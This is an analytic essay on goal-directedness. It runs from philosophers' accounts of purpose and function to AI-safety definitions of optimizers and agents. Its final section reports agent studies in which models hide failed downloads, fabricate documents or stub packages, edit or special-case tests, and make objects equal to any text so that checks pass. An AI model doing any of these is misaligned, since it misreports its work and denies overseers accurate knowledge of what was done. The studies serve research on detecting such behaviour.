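On Wright's account, the furnace lights because lighting it tends to warm the house. Lighting a furnace normally warms a house, and the builder connected the thermostat to the furnace for that reason. The thermostat still resembles the marble in one respect, since it would keep switching the furnace on all winter if a plumber connected the furnace to the radiators next door and its own house stayed cold. The explanation therefore depends on what the builder knew and wanted. Jonas would call this a purpose that the thermostat serves, but Wright's second condition places no limit on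 whose reasons may supply the "because".

Scheffler, Wright and Woodfield can all explain why a cat crouches at an empty mousehole. For Scheffler, the cat has caught mice by crouching before. For Wright, crouching at mouseholes tends to catch mice. For Woodfield, the cat presumably wants a mouse and thinks the hole is a likely place to find one. Taylor's formula has trouble with this case because catching a mouse does not require crouching at an empty hole. If there are mice in the barn, it requires going to the barn. The formula gives the right answer only if we ask what the goal requires as things appear to the cat, and the account then depends on something very like the cat's beliefs.

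The accounts differ most clearly in the hairpin example. The boy was clearly trying to open the cupboard, but he had no past successes with locks, and poking a lock with a hairpin that thick doesn't tend to open it. He didn't need the hairpin to open the cupboard either, except in his own view. Woodfield's account fits this case because the boy wanted the cupboard open and thought the hairpin might open it.

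Wright could describe the boy's behavior more broadly, as poking about in a mechanism to see what would happen. This sometimes works, and children may do it for that reason. But it also tends to break mechanisms, make noise and annoy parents. If we can adjust the description until it gives the right goal, we already know the goal by some other means. Nissen raised the extreme version of this case when he said that Wright cannot account for unrequired behavior directed toward impossible goals. For example, no kind of construction tends to square the circle, however broadly we describe it.

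### A cat with no past, and plants with no wants

The boy had never succeeded with a lock, but he had been alive for some years. A more extreme case is a creature with no past at all. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and happening to assemble an exact copy of him out of other matter. Suppose the lightning assembles a cat instead. The cat gets up, hears scratching and crouches in front of a mousehole. It will pounce on the first mouse that comes out and go hungry if none does. But it has never learned anything, it has no ancestors, and nobody built it, so on a historical reading of Wright's conditions it is not after a mouse.

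Someone who holds the historical view can accept this result and say that our judgment misleads us because we are so used to cats with histories. This seems acceptable for some traits. If cats had an appendix, we could agree that the new cat's was not left over from anything. But it is much harder to believe that the new cat isn't hunting, because we would have to treat two cats differently even though they behave alike and are alike inside. A supporter could also say that the cat acquires a goal once it has caught a few mice, but then it would not have been hunting when it caught the first few.

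An account based on wants gives the swamp cat a goal at once, since its brain is exactly like that of a cat that wants a mouse. The account has trouble with things that have no brain. Mayr counted a bacterium's swimming toward oxygen as goal-directed, and a root that grows around a stone toward water looks much like a cat going around a chair. If goals require real wants and beliefs, neither the bacterium nor the root has one, and the growth of a tadpole into a frog, the case Nagel used against Woodfield, isn't goal-directed either. Some biologists would include such cases by attributing intelligence to plants or knowledge to single cells, in the literal sense.

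Woodfield meant his broader concept to cover these cases, but "sufficiently like wanting" is a loose condition. Okasha agrees with Nagel that a tadpole's development is not much like the deliberate pursuit of a goal. He also suggests that we may group the salmon, the tadpole and the immune system together because they all seem to us to behave as something with a goal in mind would. Psychologists have found that people tend from early childhood to see purposes where there are none. If Okasha's suggestion is right, there may be no further resemblance for an account like Woodfield's to describe.

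Behavior can mislead us about what an animal has in mind. The jumping spider *Portia* makes long detours to reach its prey, sometimes losing sight of it on the way, and seems to study the ground before setting off. Experiments show that it follows a simple rule based on the horizontal lines in its field of vision, and it has no plan of the route. The spider may still be after the prey, and most people would say that it is. Anyone who holds that goals require a plan in the animal's mind must either deny this or accept a much simpler inner state as enough, such as one that registers the prey.

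Okasha thinks that an inner representation of the goal is the most promising feature for goal-directed processes to share. The representation need not be conscious, and requiring it avoids a problem for accounts based on persistence, since people often give up or change their minds. But he points out that this would cover the tadpole only if states of its genome represent the adult frog, which is more controversial than saying that brain states represent the world.

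### What a thing is for and what it is after

These accounts had their greatest influence on a neighboring question, which is what it means for a part of an organism to have a function. Wright gave functions nearly the same form as goals. The function of *X* is *Z* just in case:

1. *Z* is a consequence of *X*'s being there.
2. *X* is there because it does *Z*.

Noble tells a story that shows what Wright's formula adds. The zoologist J. Z. Young discovered the giant nerve fiber of the squid, which triggers a jet of water that carries the squid away from predators. Wide fibers conduct faster than narrow ones, so the fiber's width helps the squid escape. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used the same fiber to work out how a nerve impulse travels, and won a Nobel Prize in 1963. Young remarked that this was a bit like giving the prize to the typewriter instead of the author. Hodgkin and Huxley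 explained how the fiber works. On Wright's formula, its function is rapid escape, because it results in rapid escape and squids have it for that reason.

Koons finds Charles Taylor's influence in most later accounts, including those of Wright, Woodfield and the American philosopher Ruth Millikan. He takes Wright to represent causal theories of function, Woodfield normative theories and Millikan Darwinian ones. Millikan's theory bases a part's function on past natural selection. In 1987, John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter offered a Darwinian theory that instead bases function on how the part is likely to help the animal survive from now on. On their theory, the swamp cat's heart has a function from its first beat.

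Function and goal can differ. Okasha observes that a stag's antlers have a function but no goal, since having a goal requires activity. Wright's own example was freshwater plankton, which swim up and down each day as the light changes. Experiments with artificial light show that the goal of this swimming is to keep the light around them fairly constant. Wright thought its function was to keep their oxygen supply constant, because oxygen varies with sunlight. Okasha corrects the biology, since the benefit is probably something else that goes with light, such as avoiding predators, but he accepts that a behavior's function may be something that only accompanies its goal.

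The plankton are a problem for Wright's account of goals. Their swimming tends to keep them away from predators, and they swim that way because it does, since those that swam differently got eaten. If natural selection can supply the "because", avoiding predators meets both of his conditions for a goal. Yet the plankton would follow a lamp into a shoal of fish. For Wright's account to make light the goal and safety the function, the "because" has to refer to what controls the swimming when identifying the goal, and to the history of the species when identifying the function.

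Wright also thought that a function could lie further along the chain of results than the goal. Okasha doubts that this ever requires us to treat the two as different. For example, a bird flies to a bush, eats berries and so survives the winter. If natural selection favored survival, it also favored eating, because the eating produced the survival. We can then call eating the function of the flight as well as its goal. Where to stop along such a chain is partly a matter of convention.

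By the end of the century, philosophers of biology had largely moved from goals to functions. Okasha connects this with the decline of cybernetics and with the fact that biologists talk constantly about functions but seldom about goals. But some recent writers think that functions depend on goals. On Tugby's definition, a part performs a function when what it does contributes causally to a goal of the system it belongs to. For example, a donkey curls its upper lip to expose an organ that detects pheromones, and exposing the organ helps the donkey survive. Nahas similarly argues that stating a function means explaining why something takes part in the activity of an agent that has a goal. If either is right, explaining goals in terms of functions is circular.

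### Goals as something basic

Tugby therefore needs an account of goals that does not depend on functions, and he doubts that a reductive one will work. His main target is Nagel's attempt to replace talk of goals with talk of behavior and causes, including what a system would do under other conditions. He asks a question modeled on one in Plato's *Euthyphro*. Does the trapped dog have the goal of leaving the cave because it would go out if the door opened, or would it go out because leaving is its goal? A reductive account needs the first answer, but the second is more natural, because something about the dog has to make it true that it would go out, and the obvious candidate is what it is trying to do.

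The question also applies to Woodfield's account, because wanting to leave the cave may already be a way of having a goal. Tugby doubts that intentionality, the capacity of thoughts to be about things, can be explained without teleology. If so, Woodfield tells us which goals come first but doesn't explain goals in terms of anything else. Wright's account does not start from wants, but it had difficulty with the cases of the boy with the hairpin and the swamp cat.

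Tugby proposes that we stop trying to reduce goals and treat many of them as grounded in powers. A power is a property a thing has now that concerns what it may or may not do later. A dry lump of sugar is soluble even if it never meets water. A goal grounded in a power would likewise be present whether or not the animal ever reached it, and nothing in the future would have to cause anything.

This account explains failure well. But sugar has the power to dissolve and isn't trying to, so Tugby has to say which powers amount to goals. The philosopher George Molnar had suggested that physical powers have the marks of intentionality, which would make the sugar more like the dog, but Tugby thinks this view has serious problems. The marble is also a problem, since it has a power to roll. Tugby leaves his readers to judge whether we should accept that it is goal-directed to a small degree.

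## Whether current definitions of goal-directed AI exclude thermostats

Tugby's question about the marble has a practical version in AI safety. An AI system that pursues goals competently might do harm in circumstances its designers never considered, so AI safety researchers want to recognize such a system before anyone relies on it. Since 2018, several of them have proposed definitions of goal-directedness and tested them on much the same objects as the philosophers did, including thermostats, stones and a ball in a valley.

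### The bottle cap and the liver

In reinforcement learning, a training process adjusts a program until its actions earn a lot of reward. Filan (2018), in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, worried that training might produce a program that itself searches for actions and ranks them by a standard other than reward. That standard could agree with the reward throughout training and differ from it later. Filan wanted a definition of optimization that would let someone tell from a program's code, without running it, whether it was optimizing anything.

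Under one kind of definition, which Filan found in work by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Caspar Oesterheld, a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system did not exist or did something random. A bottle cap would then be optimizing the amount of water in the bottle, because the bottle keeps its water much longer with the cap on. Filan thought that the cap was only a rigid object and that its designer had done the optimizing.

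Filan admitted that the bottle cap example was not very strong, because Yudkowsky could answer that it is simpler to describe the cap as a rigid object than as an optimizer. His liver is harder to dismiss because it is complicated. Without it, Filan would die and earn nothing, and given how the rest of his body works, he could hardly imagine anything his liver could do that would make him much richer. So on this definition his liver is optimizing his bank balance. This is the old difficulty of multiple goals. The liver keeps him healthy and his health lets him earn money, but the definition gives no reason to treat one of these results rather than another as the goal.

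The definition also leaves out some things that do optimize. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan borrowed a kind of example that philosophers use against the principle that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided doing. Such a case might involve a house with two thermostats, one that runs the furnace and another that takes over the moment the first fails. Removing the first thermostat would not change the temperature, so by this definition it optimizes nothing, even though it is running the furnace.

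Filan concluded that a definition should refer to a system's internal workings, but in a later review of his post he wrote that he knew of no such definition that avoided his counterexamples. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019), as quoted in *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes*, defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an explicitly represented objective. This excludes caps, livers, marbles and thermostats, because they do not search. But it also seems to exclude a program that finds the lowest point of the curve (*x* − 3)² by setting the slope, 2(*x* − 3), to zero, since the program gets 3 without trying any other value. The jumping spider that follows a simple rule to its prey would probably not count either.

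### A ball in a valley

In 2020 Alex Flint, another writer on AI safety, proposed looking at how a whole system moves instead of comparing the world with and without one of its parts. He defined an optimizing system as one that tends toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, its basin of attraction, even when something disturbs it on the way. A bottle with its cap on does not qualify, because spilled water does not return to the bottle. A ball in a valley qualifies because it rolls to the bottom from any starting point there, even if someone kicks it on the way, unless the kick is hard enough to send it over the ridge and out of the basin.

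This is close to Nagel's account. The target configurations correspond to his state *G*, and a kick from which the ball recovers is a primary variation. Nagel added the independence requirement to exclude the marble, whereas Flint's definition includes the ball. Flint also avoids Wimsatt's question about how to divide a feedback system into parts, because he never separates the thing that steers from the thing it steers.

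However, Flint's definition does not tell us whose goal it is, because it leaves open which part of an optimizing system is the agent and which is its environment, as Kenton, Kumar and colleagues point out in *Discovering Agents* (2022). Flint suggested looking for redirectability, which a thermostat has because turning its dial sends the whole house toward a different temperature. Kenton and colleagues do not see how this would identify the agent, since a change to almost any part alters the outcome. The old distinction between a force and a signal may help. New insulation also changes the temperature of a house, but only somewhat and after a lot of work, while the dial takes hardly any effort and lets us choose the temperature.

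It is also unclear how to measure whether a set is small. If we describe coffee only by its temperature, it moves from a wide range of starting temperatures to a single final temperature. Flint made an exception for processes that merely increase entropy, and cooling is one because it spreads the coffee's heat around the room. But friction turns the ball's motion into heat, so the ball and the ground together gain entropy too. The ball's target is small only if we ignore the molecules of the ground.

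Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, argues that all goal-directed behavior depends on the observer. Her example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that controls a small door between two chambers of gas and lets molecules pass only from right to left, until they are all on the left. If the system is only the gas, its entropy falls, and we can say that the gas has the goal of shrinking. If we include the demon's memory, which has to record where the molecules were, the entropy stays the same and the goal disappears. Samengo concludes that observers make agents by choosing where to draw the boundary. Some choices still lead to better predictions than others. If the demon regularly stopped working, an observer who always expected the gas to shrink would be wrong during those periods.

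### Agents and devices

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett made successful prediction the test of whether to talk about a thing's goals. We take the physical stance when we predict a thing from its construction and the laws of physics, and the intentional stance when we predict it by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this choice into a calculation. They describe a system as a device by saying what output it gives for each history of inputs. They describe it as an agent by naming a quantity that it maximizes, apart from occasional mistakes. An observer begins with even odds between the two, watches the system, and applies Bayes's rule:

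*P*(agent) = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

Here *A* is the probability that the agent descriptions together assigned to what the system did, and *D* is the same for the device descriptions. Each description has a prior weight, and in the most general version of the theory that weight halves with each extra bit of length.

A falling stone counts as a device, because Newton's laws explain why it falls in a parabola and "it wants to reach the ground" does not. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is at the other extreme. A mechanical description of the network is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short, so the intentional stance suits the network even though it only reacts to the position on the board.

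Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat "on the knife edge" because the rule "heat if the room is too cold" is about as simple as the goal of keeping the room near its setting. If each description takes 20 bits and predicts the thermostat perfectly, the two have equal weight, and the thermostat has a 50 percent chance of being an agent. If the goal took 23 bits to state, its weight would be one eighth as large, and the chance would fall to one in nine. A different description language could easily reverse the result.

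The method was tested on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four balloons. A device could react only to its last move and what was in front of it, and an agent could have any one of the four balloons as its goal.

| What the triangle did | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 900 to 1 |
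| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have done | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The method gave the clumsy triangle a higher probability of being an agent than the efficient one, partly because a longer path gives more evidence. In another run, the triangle turned whenever it met a wall, and the method classified it as a device with high confidence. Orseau and colleagues say that one might be tempted to describe this triangle as wanting to avoid walls, but that the simple rule removes that appearance. This was a weaker test than it seems, because avoiding walls was not among the four goals an agent could have.

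This method repairs the phrase "may be interpreted" in the 1943 definition by making the observer explicit and allowing one interpretation to be better than another. But the answer depends on what the observer already knows, as it did for Braithwaite's streams and Nagel's known laws. Orseau and colleagues accept this by calling the probability subjective. Filan had objected to definitions that depend on the observer's knowledge, because someone who has a program's source code can compute what it will do, so the program would not count as an optimizer for that person.

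### Changing what an action does

Kenton and colleagues add two objections. First, if a system makes only one choice between two options, every possible behavior already has a very short description, so describing the system by its goal can't make that description shorter. Second, the method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe behaves perfectly for stopping the water, but only by accident.

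"Discovering Agents" defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects. By this definition, a rock in a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and the mouse slips the opposite way one time in four. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten, so going right gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 percent. The experimenter can change how the mouse's actions lead to cheese.

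| Change | Chance of cheese if the mouse goes right | Chance if it goes left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 30% |
| Cheese is on the left nine times in ten | 30% | 70% |
| Mouse slips three times in four | 30% | 70% |
| Both changes | 70% | 30% |

A mouse that goes left after either change alone but right after both is adapting to what its actions do. It needs a chance to notice the change, for example by playing the game many times.

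Kenton and colleagues also use such experiments to separate ends from means. Suppose the experimenter makes the cheese appear at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to how slippery the ice is, it valued its position only as a way to get the cheese. Braithwaite could not make this distinction by comparing favorable sets, since a rat reaches its food box at least as often as it eats.

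A thermostat fails the main test, which is whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects. If somebody replaced the heater with a device that cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is not an agent by itself. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooling device. They treat most reinforcement learning in the same way. The training process is an agent, but the finished program usually is not, because it will not adapt when its actions start to have different effects.

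Kenton and colleagues' definition resembles Charles Taylor's. He held that an animal acts for a goal when it does whatever the goal requires, as the mouse does when it changes direction. But Taylor varies the animal's surroundings, so his cat meets a fence with a gap on the left or on the right. A thermostat handles that kind of variation quite well, since it responds to cold days and open windows. It fails only when its own action has a new effect, which is the case Kenton and colleagues test. Their test is closer to Perry's 1917 requirement that a response depend on its having a certain result. Wright required much the same, but he looked for the dependence in the past. Because Kenton and colleagues ask what would happen, the cat that lightning assembled in a swamp can be an agent from the start, as long as it would learn to leave holes where crouching never worked.

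Counting the creator as part of the system is less satisfactory, because a bottle cap together with its manufacturer is then an agent in the same sense as a thermostat together with its designer. The manufacturer would have designed the cap differently if screwing it on had let the water out. In both cases the part that adapts is a person, and Jonas would say that the purpose was always that person's. But the test does not always give the answer Jonas would. A thermostat that tried its switch both ways, and kept whichever position brought the room closer to the set temperature, would pass without its designer, even though it would have no needs or fears.

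The test also requires the modeler to distinguish variables that are mechanisms, meaning rules such as how slippery the ice is, from those that are ordinary events. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that Kenton and colleagues never define the difference. The same mouse counts as an agent if the modeler lists the mechanisms separately, but not if the modeler leaves them out.

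### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes or no with a number. On their definition, a variable is goal-directed toward a utility function to the extent that the hypothesis that it is optimizing that function predicts its behavior well. A utility function assigns a value to each outcome. If *π* is the system's actual policy and *U* the utility function, the score is

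MEG(*π*, *U*) = max E[ Σ ( log *q*(*d* | *s*) − log (1/*n*) ) ]

MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness". The sum runs over the system's decisions, *s* is what it can observe at each one, *d* is the option it takes, and *n* is the number of options. E is the average over what the system actually does. For each average level of utility that some policy could reach, the prediction *q* is the most random policy that reaches it, and "max" selects the *q* that predicts best. The last term subtracts the success of random guessing.

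One example is a mouse that sees cheese on one side and moves toward it 80 percent of the time. A faulty thermostat can be scored the same way. Suppose the room is equally likely to be too cold or too warm, and becomes comfortable only if the thermostat turns the furnace on when it is cold and off when it is warm. The thermostat does this correctly 80 percent of the time. The best prediction of its behavior therefore gives the correct action a probability of 0.8, and the average logarithm of the probability given to what the thermostat actually does is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing gives each action a probability of 0.5, for an average of log 0.5 = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19.

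| How often the thermostat makes the right choice | Score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 95% | 0.49 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

The last row is a thermostat with its wires crossed, which always pushes the room away from the set temperature. MacDermott and colleagues accept this result because being wrong every time is no more accidental than being right every time. They mention that one could give such systems a negative score.

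A bottle cap scores zero because it can do only one thing. A system also scores zero for any result it cannot affect. The rat scores zero for warming the air of its maze because every route warms the air equally. The score handles this better than plasticity does. It also reverses Braithwaite's view that an end is more of a goal if it comes about under more conditions. For MacDermott and colleagues, an end is less of a goal if more policies would reach it, because reaching it is weaker evidence of trying. They tested this in a small simulated grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew toward it. The best policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square, 16.8 when it was three squares, and 18.9 when it was four.

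The score does not solve the problem of intermediate results. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect a later result only through an earlier one, the system scores at least as high for the earlier result as for the later one. Filan's liver would therefore score at least as high for his health as for his bank balance, if it affects the balance only through his health. But the theorem also applies to the liver's earlier effects, all the way back to its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues note that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for its own actions if the utility function may be complicated enough. They therefore advise leaving a system's own actions out of the targets, and say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would tell us little.

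MacDermott and colleagues also admit that the score covers only the circumstances a system meets. If the food has always been in the northeast corner, the goals of reaching the corner and reaching the food predict the rat's behavior equally well. They suggest that changing the circumstances, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate true goals from spurious ones, but they leave this to later work.

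### Cheese that is not there

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of this kind can be objective. For their first objection, they imagine the mouse in a grid with no cheese. Every path is then equally good, so wandering at random looks the same as pursuing the cheese. They conclude that the definition counts any agent as goal-directed toward anything it cannot influence.

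That conclusion is wrong as it stands, because the formula gives every path a score of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard know this, and reply that zero is also the highest possible score in that grid, so all behaviors there are equally goal-directed. But the score compares a system with blind guessing, not with the best available score, so it is not a problem for the definition that every path scores zero. The example is more damaging in reverse, because a hungry mouse that searches every square of the empty grid is surely after cheese, yet its score for getting cheese is also zero. This is the problem of the missing goal-object again, and the natural reply is still to measure what the mouse would do in grids that contain cheese.

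Rajcic and Søgaard's other two cases have less force. In one, a stone replaces the mouse, and they grant that the rule about influence may already deal with it. In the other, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. If only the mouse's final position has value, the score is zero, which seems right, though they fairly note that the answer depends on how we model the mouse's choices. They think another method by Everitt and colleagues (2025) could help with all these cases, since it first estimates what an agent can do and then measures how fully the agent uses those abilities.

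They also ask how anyone could tell whether a mouse's goal is to eat this piece of cheese, to eat any cheese, or to save this piece for later. This is Scheffler's difficulty of multiple goals. A new objection is that the formula does not allow for loops in the causal diagram. Such a loop arises when two mice compete for the cheese, because each mouse's best move depends on the other's. Game theory can handle these loops, but the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This objection is not needed to doubt that a thermostat has goals, but it matters for AI systems, which in real use usually deal with people and other programs.

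Looking inside the system has problems too. Xu and Rivera trained a classifier to recognize goal-directed models from their internal activity. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that different systems can pursue the same goal by different inner means, and that a goal may not lie wholly inside the system. For example, a mouse may be searching for cheese while aware only of searching for something yellow. Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, but their classifiers did no better than chance at telling from a network's weights which task it had learned. This is weak evidence against Xu and Rivera's method, since it used raw weights instead of internal activity, and two networks can compute the same thing with different weights. For example, reordering the units in a hidden layer changes the order of the weights but not the network's output.

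Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to put agents in realistic simulations and watch for features such as persistence, without assuming that the agents have internal goals. But persistence is always toward something, so the observer still has to decide what that is. MacDermott and colleagues had already conceded much of the general criticism. They wrote that the score measures the *evidence* a set of variables gives about a policy's goal-directedness, and that a low score does not mean a system has no goal.

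### Whether a small score is an answer

These researchers face the same difficulty that Okasha found in Nagel and Mayr. According to *Defining optimization*, a page on research into the theory of agents, there is no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system, and people tend to feel they know one when they see it. When a definition includes the thermostat, researchers can conclude that either the definition or their intuition is wrong. Treating goal-directedness as a matter of degree seems to avoid this choice, since the thermostat can then count as barely goal-directed.

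The score as it stands does not exclude thermostats. A perfect thermostat gets 0.69 for each decision, the highest possible score for a choice between two options and the same as a mouse that always goes to the cheese. Scores add up over decisions, so if the thermostat switches the furnace on or off 20 times a day for 90 days, and every choice matters equally, its total is about 1,250, compared with 0.69 for the mouse that chose once. The marble also scores well if we treat the direction it rolls as a decision between two options.

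To rank the thermostat near the bottom, we have to count the kinds of change it can cope with. It can handle cold weather and an open window, but not a heater that cools, a lamp next to its sensor, or a plumber who connects the furnace to the house next door, whereas a person who wanted to be warm could handle all of these. The list of changes could come from Flint's disturbances and the experiments of Kenton and colleagues. The ranking would then be sensible, but, as with Braithwaite's favorable sets, nobody has a rule for counting the conditions.

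A ranking of this sort answers the complaint about coffee, because a quantity can be useful even if everything has some of it. With a ranking, one can also accept the complaint about thermostats, as Rosenblueth and Wiener did in 1950, with little harm to the definition. This should largely satisfy a critic who thought that a thermostat does too little to have a goal, since a low rank means nearly the same thing. It would not satisfy Jonas, who objected that nothing matters to a thermostat, however many changes it can cope with. A robot that adapted to every change on the list would rank at the top, and Jonas would still deny that it had purposes.

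One could also keep the concept of feedback and drop that of purpose. In *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025) start from Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem that every good regulator of a system must contain a good approximation of that system. Their examples of regulation include a thermostat that returns a room to its setting. They then treat intelligence as regulation without purpose, and warn that much behavior that looks purposeful is not. This removes the question about thermostats, but only by giving up the concept of purpose, which the 1943 paper set out to save.

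## Language-model agents whose goal is absent or unclear

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as running a command or opening a file, and receives the result, until the work ends. The software around the model, called the harness, determines which actions the model can take and what information it gets back. Someone studying such an agent knows more than someone watching a cat at a mousehole, because the instructions are on record and usually so is the text the model produced as it worked. An experimenter can also make sure that the thing the agent is looking for does not exist.

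### Sent for something that is not there

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave eleven models 200 small jobs that could not go as planned. In one kind of job, the experimenters told the agent that an attached file held everything it needed, but they had disabled every tool that could open it. GPT-4.1 did best, leaving the failure out of its answer in 27.5 percent of cases, and Kimi-k2 did worst, at 97.5 percent. In another kind, the agent had to download a document that did not exist online and then use it for a second task. Most of the models very rarely mentioned that the download had failed. In a significant share of cases, the agent wrote a document itself and presented it as the real one.

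A third kind of task resembles the torpedo's encounter with a decoy. The agent could not open the file the user had named, but a readable file with a similar name was next to it and seemed to answer the question. GLM-4.5 used the wrong file without saying so in 90 percent of cases, while Llama-3.1-405B rarely did. Unlike the torpedo, which could not tell a decoy from a ship, these agents could tell the files apart because the harness had sent them an error message about the right one.

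Guo and colleagues call this behavior "upward deception", after the way subordinates hide bad news from a boss, but their definition does not mention intentions. Let Φ be 1 if a task appears to have succeeded and 0 if it appears to have failed. Deception occurs when

Φ(final report, goal) > Φ(record of what the agent did, goal)

This can happen only when the report looks like a success but the record shows a failure. An agent that could not open the file, answered correctly from general knowledge and did not disclose its source would count. The percentages measure how often agents did not disclose a failure. Some of these omissions are due to strict output formats, which Guo and colleagues found made them more common. An agent that must answer A, B, C or D has no place to write "I could not open the file". GPT-5, one of the eleven models tested, judged all the answers.

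*DecepEval* (2026) narrows the situation to one decision. The agent has seen that its download failed and must write a status report for someone who can't see its files or logs. It can disclose the error and mark the work as pending, or it can invent a location for the missing document. Because the agent can always report the failure, a false report is harder to explain innocently.

*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026), a student report from Uppsala University, comes closest to the case of the lost ring. Matter wrote four small software projects, each of which requires an invented package. A file in each project explains where the package supposedly comes from, such as a private company server, so the agent has a description of something it cannot get. Its job is to make the project ready to run, and such agents often treat passing tests as proof that they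 have done so. Here the tests can pass only if the agent writes a fake package or alters the tests.

The agents first tried to install the package normally. When that failed, nearly all of them wrote a stub, a dummy that has the package's name but does none of its work. Matter then added a rule forbidding stubs and requiring the agent to report that it could not set up the project. The table gives the results for one harness, SetupX, running the model Qwen3.5 Plus.

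| Instructions | Runs | Faked the package | Refused | Ran out of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule added to the original prompt | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Rule added to a shortened prompt | 8 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Rule added to a shortened prompt with padding | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The rule helped, but the agent still faked the package in 15 of 24 runs. When Matter put the same rule in the project's documentation instead, agents faked the package in 21 of 24 runs, partly because many never opened the file. The best results came from a simpler harness with a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem. Matter tried two models there, Qwen3.5 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, and neither cheated in any of the 16 runs. This is encouraging but not conclusive, since an agent that cheated one time in six would complete 16 runs without cheating about 5 percent of the time.

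Writing a stub isn't dishonest in itself, since programmers do it whenever a component is late, but Matter counted every passing run as fabrication, whatever the agent reported. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents refrain from acting when they should, gives more weight to openness. When a necessary tool fails, an agent can still count as having stopped properly if it clearly labels the parts of its output that nobody can verify, but not if it invents the missing information or presents a workaround as complete.

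Whether a substitute is acceptable also depends on what the person wanted. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) builds unsolvable tasks by removing something that every valid plan needs, and compares them to making tea with no cup. Most people who want tea would accept it in a bowl, but someone who needs a package to check security signatures would not accept a dummy that approves everything. The agent made a similar substitution in one of Matter's trials. When it could not find a secret key that a security test depended on, it invented one and changed the test's expected answer to match.

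The 1943 definition requires signals from the goal, and a package that does not exist cannot send any. But if the agents' goal was to make the tests pass, the definition fits them rather well, because they used each test result to correct their course and stopped when the tests passed. The woman who lost her ring would not make a copy, put it in a drawer and stop searching. Most of the agents did roughly that, so perhaps they never had the kind of goal she had.

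The runs that ended in refusal are different. In one, the agent wrote that it should not fake the package and that it could not set up the project because the package was unreachable. It stopped while the tests were still failing, so its goal was not to pass them by any means. Any description of what it was doing has to mention the package, which raises the old difficulty that the goal object may not exist. Adams's answer, that an inner representation stands for the goal, looks more promising here than it did for the torpedo, because the agent's description of the package can be read whether or not the package exists.

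When Matter removed real components from three existing projects, SetupX found the genuine parts in public sources and restored them, so agents do not simply prefer fakes. Much like the cat that would leave its mouse for salmon, SetupX seems to have had a preferred goal and a fallback. Its goal seems to have been the real component if it could get it and a passing test otherwise.

### The task or the score

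In ordinary programming work, a passing test and a working program go together, as the food and the northeast corner of the maze did for the rat. An experimenter has to move the food to find out which one the rat was after. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) did the equivalent for coding agents in *ImpossibleBench*, taking tasks from two established collections and changing the tests to contradict the written specification.

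The "one-off" version of the tests changed a single expected answer, so a function that should return 4 might have to return 5. The "conflicting" version kept the right answer and added a wrong one, so no consistent function could satisfy both. The agents' instructions gave the specification priority and prohibited modifying the tests, so any pass meant that the agent had broken its instructions.

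GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the one-off tasks drawn from real software projects and 54 percent of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9 percent of the one-off versions of short algorithm problems. Some agents rewrote the tests. Others technically followed the rule by writing a program that recognized the test, or one that counted the test's calls and gave a different answer the second time. In one case GPT-5 created an object that counted as equal to any text.

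Zhong and colleagues then varied the conditions. The figures below all concern conflicting tests.

| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | Software projects | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Software projects | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and ask for a person | Software projects | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
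| Option to stop and ask for a person | Software projects | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The loosest instructions told the agent to follow the specification and pass all the tests, but it was impossible to do both. An agent could pass the tests, as instructed, only by violating the specification, so passing them is poor evidence that it cared only about the score. The strictest instructions told the agent to stop and explain if the tests were flawed, so the cheating that remained under them is better evidence.

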